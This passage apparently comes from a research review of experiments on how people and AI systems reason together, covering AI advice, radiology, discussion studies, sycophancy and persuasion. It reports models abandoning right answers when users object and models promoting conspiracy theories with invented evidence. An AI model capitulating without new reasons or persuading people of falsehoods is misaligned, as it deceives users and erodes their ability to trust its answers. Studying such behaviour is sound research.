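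The tasks differed in ways that may explain the contrasting results. Córdova and colleagues told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so anyone who had all the facts could identify that candidate by counting. Their participants also started with facts that pointed to different candidates, whereas everyone in the other experiment started with facts that favoured the same wrong city. However, some of the improvement may have come more from getting members to agree than from helping them work out the answer. A group counted as right only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the facilitator were far more likely to be unanimous. In some of these groups, the facilitator may only have helped two members who were already right persuade the third.

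Neither experiment shows what happens when the AI holds some of the facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) found that groups made up entirely of language models do not reliably pool facts held by different members. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) put a human in charge of AI agents that each held part of the information and could talk only to the leader. People who led the AI agents well also tended to lead human teams well (a correlation of 0.81), and the successful leaders asked more questions.

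## Experiments in which people receive AI advice without discussion

In most experiments on human-AI judgment up to 2023, an AI gave an answer and a person then decided, without being able to question the AI. These experiments show how people weigh an AI's view against their own, which they also have to do in a conversation. They can't show whether the AI's reasons would have held up in a discussion.

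### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. The researchers converted each comparison to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of about 2.3 points.

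Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07). The 0.64 may be too high, because they also found signs that journals were more likely to publish studies in which AI helped people.

When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same set-up for several tasks and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with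 the AI, a large improvement but still less accurate than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. That may be true, but the split could appear even if people judged advice equally well whether or not they were better than the AI, because favouring one's own answers loses more accuracy when the AI's are better. Suppose people always adopt 40 per cent of the AI's good corrections and give up 20 per cent of their own right answers when the AI disagrees. If only the person is right on 15 questions and only the AI on 10, there are 4 corrections and 3 corruptions, and the pair finishes one question ahead of the person, who was the better of the two. With the numbers reversed, there are 6 corrections and 2 corruptions, so the person gains four questions. But the AI was five ahead, so the pair finishes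 one behind it.

The results also varied a lot around the averages. The pair was more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks. On average, neither explaining the AI's answer nor showing its confidence made a significant difference.

These systems are old. Just over half of the comparisons involved deep-learning models, and the rest used simpler statistical models or, in 65 cases, a "Wizard of Oz" system, whose output the researchers simulated. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. According to Berger and colleagues, participants saw the AI's output while they were still deciding in 236 of the 370 comparisons, and answered alone first in only 114. Most participants therefore had little chance to form an independent judgment. Later experiments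 compare rules on when to show advice. Today's models are more accurate, so they are more often the stronger party, and these pairs fell short when the AI was stronger. However, people can also ask today's models to defend their answers.

### Feedback and explanations

Berger and colleagues argue that the average is so poor because participants rarely had a chance to learn. In the typical study, people answered about 30 questions in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback. With feedback, people can learn which kinds of question the AI gets wrong. That sort of record of the AI's errors would have solved the 34 cases in the No Free Lunch theorem example.

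Berger and colleagues estimated synergy separately for experiments with and without feedback.

| Experiments | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explained its answers, without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explained its answers, with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The contrast is largest when the AI explained its answers. This may be because an explanation can make a wrong answer as convincing as a right one, unless people can learn which explanations tend to accompany right answers. But the interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and the estimate comes from only 24 comparisons in four papers.

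The evidence is also correlational, because none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Researchers who provided feedback may have chosen tasks that were easier to learn or that people were already better at. Berger and colleagues added each of the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered to their analysis, one at a time, and feedback was still associated with higher synergy. This makes those factors a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out differences that nobody recorded. However, most studies report only average performance over all questions, including the early ones, so the estimates may understate what people achieve once they have learned. An experiment has tested the effect of feedback in conversations where an AI tries to persuade people.

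### Whether participants could have found the right answer

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, raise the more basic objection that researchers can't show that people decide badly without comparing their choices with the best choice available from the same information. For example, if a participant sees a weather forecast and takes an umbrella but it stays dry, that may still have been the best decision given the forecast. Participants therefore need to know enough about how the forecast relates to the weather, and how the researchers will score their choices, for a perfectly rational person to work out what to do.

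Hullman and colleagues checked 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information in at least one condition to support that conclusion.

This objection affects the explanation of the poor results more than the results themselves. People who scored 69 per cent with an AI that scored 73 per cent alone were less accurate than the AI, regardless of what they could have known about it. But an ideal reasoner given the same instructions might have done no better, so their score is weak evidence of bias. It may still reflect how well people ordinarily use AI advice, since many people who consult an AI also don't know how often it is right on their kind of question.

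### Two mistakes in combining evidence

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared people with an ideal reasoner more directly. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. In some cases they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the X-ray. No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so the researchers counted a condition as present if the average probability from five experienced chest radiologists was above 50 per cent.

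The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18 per cent, but didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when the AI was uncertain. The radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, since seeing patients' clinical histories reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

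Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

odds after seeing the AI = (strength of the AI's evidence)ᵇ × (radiologist's own odds)ᵈ.

Odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the radiologist's odds. For an ideal reasoner, b and d both equal 1. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. Evidence that should have multiplied their odds by 10 multiplied them by only 1.8.

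The AI sometimes made radiologists less accurate because they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. They also gave the prediction too little weight, but that mistake alone can't explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who only underweights good evidence still benefits from seeing it, because she moves in the right direction, though not far enough.

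Suppose that 10 per cent of all patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a hazy patch on an X-ray and puts the probability at 50 per cent, while the AI puts it at 30. Suppose also that among patients who get these two estimates, 40 per cent have the condition, so she should lower her estimate. A radiologist who treats the AI as independent compares its 30 per cent with the 10 per cent for all patients, and takes it as further evidence of disease. The strength of that evidence would be

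(0.3/0.7) / (0.1/0.9) = 3.9.

With the estimated weights, her estimate rises to 59 per cent. If she gave the AI full weight but still treated it as independent, her estimate would rise to 79 per cent. In a case like this, telling her to trust the AI more would make her less accurate, because underweighting its advice reduces the error from counting the same evidence twice.

To test the explanation, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by what treating the AI as independent would imply. The average error, measured as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the experts' verdict, was 0.22.

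| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

The AI made radiologists substantially more accurate on a quarter of the assessments and less accurate on most of the rest. The improvement in the first row and the losses in the other two almost exactly cancel out, so the average effect is about zero despite the AI's influence.

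Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. The researchers had told the radiologists how the AI performed on various conditions and shown them its output for 50 example patients. That is a small number for learning how one's own mistakes overlap with an AI's, so Hullman and colleagues' objection may partly apply here too. *Combining Human Expertise* also concerns an image classifier that gives only probabilities. If an AI could point to the hazy patch as the reason for its 30 per cent estimate, a radiologist might realise she had already taken the patch into account.

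Of the radiologists, 48 per cent became more accurate with the AI. According to *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which reanalyses the same data, those with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. Practice may also change how people respond to AI advice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis report that radiologists in one hospital system at first rejected 30 per cent of the lung clots that an AI flagged, but only 12 per cent by the second year. This drop doesn't by itself show that they had learned which flags to reject.

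Groups can underweight AI advice for different reasons. Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology experiment, described a similar experiment with fact-checkers in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. The fact-checkers sometimes overruled an AI that was 95 per cent sure, mainly because they overrated their own information. The radiologists judged their own information about right but underrated the AI's. Moehring suggests training AI systems to concentrate on information that people are not already using, which would make the AI's information more independent of theirs.

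Until radiologists get better at combining the AI's predictions with their own judgement, Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. When missing a disease does enough harm, their best policy involves a radiologist in 51 per cent of cases, mostly without AI help. If radiologists combined the two ideally, the best policy would show them the AI's prediction in every case they handled.

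### Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

People who are unsure of an answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects whether people do this. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong. From the second experiment on, the researchers showed recorded wrong answers from the model.

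The fourth experiment had 843 participants. The researchers paid some of them 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this at every question. These participants lost nothing for answering "I don't know."

| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
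| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With the AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know", but they also gave fewer right answers. In the three experiments where researchers scored answers as right or wrong, unpaid participants were right 27.5 per cent of the time without the AI and 9.2 per cent with it. So the AI led some people to abandon right answers, or kept them from reaching right answers they would have found alone.

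They were also much more confident, even though they were wrong most often, so their stated confidence would have misled anyone using it to decide whom to trust. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Among paid participants, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

Payment helped somewhat. People asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, said "I don't know" more often and gave more right answers. Since the advice was the same, some of the earlier mistakes must have come from carelessness rather than a lack of knowledge. But at the rates in the table, paid participants would still have lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions with the AI, compared with 3 cents without it. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would raise the rate of "I don't know" less when the AI was available, but they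 found no significant difference in any of the three experiments that tested this.

The AI's advice misled people even when they had not asked for it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, as AI summaries do in search engines. Unpaid participants answered "I don't know" 35 per cent of the time without the AI and 1 per cent of the time with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reliance on the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But the participants didn't know that. When the researchers gave the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. People who have had good answers from such models have some reason to expect another. The participants' mistake may have been to trust an unfamiliar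 model as much as a familiar one, or to be so sure of an answer they couldn't check.

An experiment in which the AI is always wrong also cannot measure the benefits of advice. People who relied on advice just as heavily could become more accurate overall if the AI were usually right, as in the earlier example of 100 questions. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the AI is usually right or when the questions are about subjects other than films.

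People answering the film questions relied on the AI too much, while the radiologists relied on it too little. One likely reason is the radiologists' expertise, since Yaniv found that more knowledgeable people discount advice from human advisors more. The radiologists also received probabilities, whereas the film participants received a plain answer in fluent prose. A person who supervises a language model on questions beyond her own knowledge is closer to the film participants in both respects.

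## Experiments in which people and AI discuss a question as partners

In a cooperative conversation, people can question the AI's advice and tell it why they disagree, which the radiologists and the film-quiz participants could not do.

### Medical students and GPT-4 Turbo

*Knowledge Is More Than Performance* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) compared pairs of language models, trios of language models, trios of medical students, and pairs of one student and one model. The members of each group answered multiple-choice medical questions alone, discussed them in writing, and then answered again.

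For the mixed pairs, 32 students in their fourth or sixth year answered 50 questions on children's medicine and rated their confidence in each answer. They then answered all 50 again, this time with the option of discussing any question with GPT-4 Turbo in a chat app. Thirty students did so, in a total of 562 discussions. They did not have to agree with the model.

On the discussed questions, the initially more accurate partner's accuracy rose from 76.8 to 82.7 per cent, and the less accurate partner's rose from 52.6 to 81.5 per cent. Both finished above the better partner's starting score, so the pairs achieved synergy. The model was the better partner in 26 of the 30 pairs, so it mostly improved after talking to a less accurate person.

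Pairs of language models did not improve in this way. When Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro talked in pairs, the better model's accuracy fell from 80.3 to 77.7 per cent. With GPT-4.1 in place of o3, the better model's accuracy stayed at about 75 per cent, but in a repeat with older and weaker models it fell from 73.2 to 66.8 per cent.

The trios of students improved without any AI. Their average accuracy on two-option questions rose from 75.4 to 85.2 per cent, compared with a rise from 76.6 to 77.3 per cent among students who answered the questions twice without discussion. So a second attempt by itself improves accuracy very little, at least for students. The mixed pairs had no such control group.

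### Potential Conversation Synergy

Sheffer and colleagues explain the contrast by whether one partner tends to know the answer when the other is unsure. Their measure of this, Potential Conversation Synergy, uses only the answers and confidence from before the discussion. It is the number of percentage points the better partner would gain by adopting the other's answers at exactly those confidence levels where the other is more accurate:

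sum over confidence levels of (share of questions at that level) × (other partner's accuracy − better partner's accuracy), counting only levels where the difference is positive.

Grouping the mixed pairs' confidence levels into low and high gives the following figures.

| Better partner's confidence | Questions | Better partner right | Other partner right | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–2) | 106 | 24.5% | 67.0% | 8.0 points |
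| High (3–5) | 455 | 89% | 49% | 0 |

The 8.0 points are about 19% (106/561) of the 42.5-point difference in the top row. For pairs of language models, the possible gain was only about half a point, even when the measure used both models' confidence. When one model was unsure, the other was rarely more reliable.

The partners acted on their confidence. When they disagreed, the better partner ended up with the other's answer in 47.7 per cent of cases at low confidence and 8.9 per cent at high confidence. These rates alone can't account for the improvement of 5.9 points. If the better partner had switched in a random 47.7 per cent of low-confidence disagreements, it would have gained 3.8 points, and if it had switched in a random 8.9 per cent of high-confidence ones, it would have lost 2.9, for a net gain of about 1 point. Something must have helped the better partner pick which answers to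 change. It could have been the reasons in the conversation, but other explanations are possible.

### How much of the gain came from discussion

Some of the model's improvement may have come from a change in the prompt and not from the student. The researchers took the model's first answer from a short chat message in Hebrew. For its final answer, they gave it the whole conversation and told it to think step by step.

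The model's confidence score raises a similar doubt. Sheffer and colleagues asked the model each question ten more times, separately, and counted how often it repeated its answer from the chat. A score of 2 or below means it repeated that answer at most four times, so its low-confidence answers were ones it would not have given most of the time. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer might have fixed some of these errors without a student.

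The students also chose what to discuss, and they chose the hard cases.

| What happened | Cases | Student right at first | Model right at first | Disagreed at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave no answer | 214 | 89.7% | – | – |
| The student saw its answer but did not discuss it | 774 | 76.7% | 90.1% | 23.7% |
| They discussed the question | 562 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 63.9% |

Students who only saw the model's answer also improved, from 76.7 to 90.8 per cent, about the model's own accuracy on those questions. Copying could also explain most of the weaker partner's improvement in the discussions. Copying alone would have raised that partner's accuracy from 52.6 to 76.8 per cent, 4.7 points short of the 81.5 per cent reached after discussion. To measure what discussion adds to seeing an answer, the researchers would have had to choose at random which questions the students discussed.

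Potential Conversation Synergy is also a weak predictor for individual pairs and trios, explaining only about 9 per cent of the variation in gains across 56 groups. This is partly because each student discussed so few questions that chance alone could account for the differences between the mixed pairs. The link between the measure and the gains is only a correlation, since nobody assigned partners to have similar or different knowledge.

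GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model. Current models make fewer mistakes on exam questions, so students would less often know something that the model gets wrong. The result is more likely to hold for questions where people still know things that the models don't.

### How students and the model changed each other's answers

Sheffer and colleagues print some of the conversations, including one about a three-month-old girl with a fever, wheezing and low blood oxygen. GPT-4 Turbo recommended oxygen, steroids and Ventolin, a drug that opens the airways. When the student said this was wrong, the model apologised and asked why. The student replied that viral bronchiolitis, a common lung infection in infants, needs only supportive treatment. The model then changed its answer to oxygen alone, adding that steroids and Ventolin had not been shown to work for this illness. It already had the information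 it needed to answer the question, but did not use it until the student named the disease.

Another question was about a child with a stiff neck and weakness on one side of the face. The model recommended a brain scan before antibiotics. The student objected that antibiotics should start earlier, and later that the symptoms suggested meningitis. The model defended its answer through three replies, arguing in one that a slight delay would not add much risk. The student then named the option with immediate antibiotics, and the model agreed and thanked the student for the point. The new answer was correct, because standard practice is to start antibiotics before the scan when doctors suspect bacterial meningitis. But the student's last message contained no new argument, so a student who was wrong might have changed the model's answer by persisting in the same way.

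The model could also have talked students out of right answers. Both partners' averages rose, so the discussions must have corrected more answers than they made wrong, but the averages don't show how many they made wrong.

### Discussing a disagreement point by point

In those chats, the student and the model argued about the answer as a whole. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system that splits a disagreement into parts. The task was to predict whether a US university would admit an applicant to a graduate programme, given facts such as grades, test scores and the strength of recommendation letters.

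1. The participant states how much each fact raises or lowers the applicant's chances.
2. The AI shows its own rating of each fact, which comes from a statistical model trained on past decisions.
3. A language model, GPT-3.5, picks the fact on which the two differ most and asks the participant to explain.
4. The participant gives a reason or challenges the AI, and the AI responds, where possible with figures from the data.
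5. Either side can revise its rating, and they move on to another fact.

The AI revises its ratings by a formula:

new rating = [(1 − U) × AI's rating + S × participant's rating] / (1 − U + S).

U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the participant's argument, both between 0 and 1. Suppose U is 0.2, and the AI rates an applicant's grades as lowering the chance of admission by 10 points, while the participant rates them as raising it by 10. A strong argument (S = 0.8) moves the AI's rating from −10 to 0, but a weak one (S = 0.2) moves it only to −6. GPT-3.5 scores the arguments on qualities such as clarity, logic and evidence, and its scores agreed well with the researchers' own. However, a clear and well-organised argument for a false claim would also move the AI's rating.

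The experiment had 153 participants, all of whom had been admitted to a US graduate programme. Some used this system. Others made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and its rating of each fact, and then decided without discussion. The rest had no AI.

| | With discussion | With explanation only |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions right | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 68% | 71% |
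| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 47% | 65% |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 23% | 51% |

People who discussed the question with the AI were much less likely to follow its wrong advice. They were also slightly less likely to follow its right advice, but that drop was not statistically significant. Both groups made a prediction before seeing the AI's, so that step can't explain the difference between them. But only the discussion group had to rate every fact beforehand, and this may explain some or all of the effect.

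Participants expressed doubts about the AI's reasoning in 32 per cent of the conversations and accepted its arguments in 17 per cent. Some noticed that the AI rated applicants lower because of their nationality. Participants who talked with the AI trusted it less than those who saw only explanations. The explanation-only group was more confident but slightly less accurate than participants who worked alone.

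However, Ma and colleagues used only four applicants, chosen because people and the AI tended to disagree about them. The figures in the table are consistent with the AI being right about two of the four. If so, the results for wrong advice depend on only two applicants. On a wider set of applicants, the AI was right 80 per cent of the time. If people had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates on that set, they would have been right 65 per cent of the time with discussion and 64 per cent with explanations. Resisting wrong advice adds little to average accuracy when wrong advice is rare, though it may matter a great deal when the advice is wrong.

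### A chatbot that moderates a discussion

An AI can also take part in a discussion without giving an answer. In *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked 49 freelancers to find the paragraph written by a language model in each of 14 three-paragraph news articles. The participants first worked alone, then discussed the same articles in groups of two or three. In half of the 20 groups, a chatbot encouraged discussion by asking questions, such as why someone had ruled out a paragraph.

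| Groups | Right alone | Right after discussion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 45.8% | 54.8% | 8.9 points |
| With the chatbot | 48.9% | 57.4% | 8.7 points |

People improved by about the same amount with or without the chatbot. Groups that had it considered more of the possible answers and asked each other for reasons about twice as often. Their members all gave the same answer 95 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in the other groups. In the hidden-profile experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, GPT-4o also made discussion livelier without significantly improving decisions.

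Transcripts from the less successful groups suggest some reasons. The chatbot often asked its question after the group had agreed, people ignored it, and some groups decided before it had said anything. Lee and colleagues also suggest that the task may require language skills that discussion cannot supply. The chatbot could not make up for missing skills because they had designed it not to give hints about the answer.

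### Whether models keep their right answers

A model that has the right answer can help a mistaken user only if it keeps that answer when the user objects. Researchers test this by asking a model a question, sending a scripted objection to its answer, and asking again.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports both kinds of change in a small Qwen model and a small Llama model.

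| Change after the user objects | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| From a right answer to a wrong one | 41.8% | 43.1% |
| From a wrong answer to a right one | 12.5% | 14.0% |

At these rates, if a user objected to 100 of the Qwen model's answers and half of those answers were right, the model would abandon 21 right answers and correct 6 wrong ones. Objecting would make the model more accurate only if more than about three quarters of its original answers were wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for factual questions, where challenges that contained no argument turned right answers wrong but did not correct wrong ones.

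A scripted objection is less informative than what a knowledgeable user would write. The student who named bronchiolitis gave the model something to work with, and real users presumably object more often when the model is wrong. But a user who is mistaken and objects anyway can lose the correction she needed, and may take the model's surrender as confirmation. (Models can similarly echo a physician's first diagnosis.)

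*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions that they answered correctly even when the researchers swapped the options. Repeating a wrong opinion over several rounds changed more of these answers than stating it once.

Newer and larger models also change their answers when a user objects, but how often depends on what the user writes. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whether the narrator of a short story had done something wrong. For each objection, they counted how many more verdicts changed than in a control where the model simply answered again. The table gives the results for four of the models.

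| Model | User asserts the opposite verdict | User only expresses doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Across the models, how much a model changed its verdict when someone stated an opinion had almost no relation to how much it did so when someone expressed doubt. In a test that used only "Are you sure?", GPT-5-mini would seem to be one of the firmer models. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdict in either case.

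The models changed their verdicts most on stories where their own repeated answers were split. A stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on these stories than on stories where the model always gave the same verdict. This is reasonable up to a point, since an unsure judge should give more weight to a second opinion. However, there were so many stories of the second kind that they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the models that opinions moved most.

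These moral questions have no agreed answers, so a changed verdict can't be classed as a correction or an error. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell the two apart. After an objection, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without any written working. Measuring only how often the models changed their answers would make both look equally sycophantic. Users can see the difference in the reply. If a model changes its answer without giving a new reason, they have little evidence that the new answer is better.

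### How often people object in everyday use

The students in Sheffer and colleagues' experiment had an hour set aside for talking to the model but discussed only 36 per cent of the questions. People seem to object even less in ordinary use. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examined real conversations from 2023 to 2025 in which an AI assistant disputed something the user had claimed. In a random sample of 50 such cases, users pushed back in only 8 to 10 per cent. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 2 to 22 per cent. Users who did not push back may have been persuaded or just moved on, and the logs don't show who was right.

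*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined which features of a chatbot's answer are associated with users challenging it. Its data include WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.39 times as high for answers with a link as for those without one, and 0.86 times as high for answers that showed reasoning as for those that didn't. Expressions of uncertainty made no significant difference, although answers that express uncertainty are the ones that most need checking.

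This doesn't prove that showing reasoning makes people less critical, because people may ask for links on some kinds of question and for reasoning on others. The users are also unusual, since WildChat contains a high share of very heavy users, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The collection that *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes ends in May 2024 and is mostly conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which made more mistakes for users to object to than current models do.

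## Experiments in which AI tries to persuade people

In everyday chats, nobody tells the AI which answer to defend. In persuasion experiments the researchers do, and they often decide at random whether that answer is right or wrong. They can then compare how often the AI talks people out of wrong answers with how often it talks them out of right ones. If people can tell good arguments from bad, the AI should succeed more often when it argues for the truth. (Under the name consultancy, the same set-up serves as a baseline in experiments on AI debate.)

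### A quiz with paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader, either a human or Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful. A follow-up study used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and changed some of the questions.

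| Persuader | Right alone | Right after true arguments | Right after false arguments | Wrong answers corrected (net) | Right answers corrupted (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 41% | 22% |
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 34% | 23% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued against it. But people working alone got only 30 per cent of the questions wrong, so Claude had far fewer wrong answers to correct than right answers to change. The last two columns adjust for this by dividing each change by the share of answers that could have changed in that direction. On this measure, all three persuaders were more effective when they argued for the truth.

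That doesn't show that people recognised the better arguments. People tend to be less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so the wrong answers may have been easier to change. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know how confident people were beforehand.

The figures also show how reliable an AI must be before people gain from listening to it. At these rates, people who talked to Claude would beat their own score of 70.2 per cent only if it argued for the right answer on more than 55 per cent of the questions. If it did so on 75 per cent of them, they would score about 76 per cent, hardly more than if they copied it every time. (People might, of course, respond differently to a model that was usually right.)

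Claude's influence faded during the quiz. On the first question, people were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose the answer being argued for when the persuader was Claude than when it was a human, but this gap shrank by about a point per question. Nearly all of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. The rate at which people went along with Claude fell from 73 to 61 per cent after they had stayed at least 80 per cent sure of a right answer that Claude disputed. There was no such drop among people with human persuaders.

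### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. They then discussed it with a language model told to argue for or against the theory. A fact-checking model rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true.

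| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The model promoted false theories about as well as it debunked them, except where the researchers had told it to be accurate. Participants also rated the models that promoted a theory as more informative and collaborative than those that argued against one. But debunking produced more of the very large changes. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour.

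Corrections reversed the harm. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned from the researchers that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment was 49 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That figure rose to 99 per cent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence and fell to 10 per cent after the correction. However, participants heard the correction immediately and from researchers who admitted the deception, whereas someone whom a chatbot misleads at home may never get a prompt correction or an admission.

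The instruction to use only accurate information cut the promotion of theories by about two thirds and left debunking almost as effective as before. Promotion fell partly because GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory as instructed in 15 per cent of the conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. It was also only 64 per cent as persuasive as the standard model when it did argue for the theory. It could still mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which a supervisor who checks an AI's claims one at a time would miss.

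GPT-5.2 needed no such instruction. When Costello and colleagues told it to promote a theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it usually argued against the theory, and belief in it fell by 14 points. The safeguards on the other models in the table did not have this effect, so the outcome depends on each developer's choices.

### Whether people learn which AI to trust

In the meta-analysis of AI advice, pairs did better in experiments that gave outcome feedback, but none of those experiments assigned feedback at random. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned outcome feedback in conversations.

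Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than an exact model of the Earth at the same size. Participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor.

1. In the first four conversations, the advisor built up a record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.
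2. In each group, it agreed with the participant's first answer on two of these questions and disagreed on the other two.
3. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed.

After each conversation, participants answered the question again. Those with feedback then learned the correct answer. The table gives the share who switched to the advisor's answer on the fifth question.

| Fifth question and type of advice | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
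|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Participant confident and right, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
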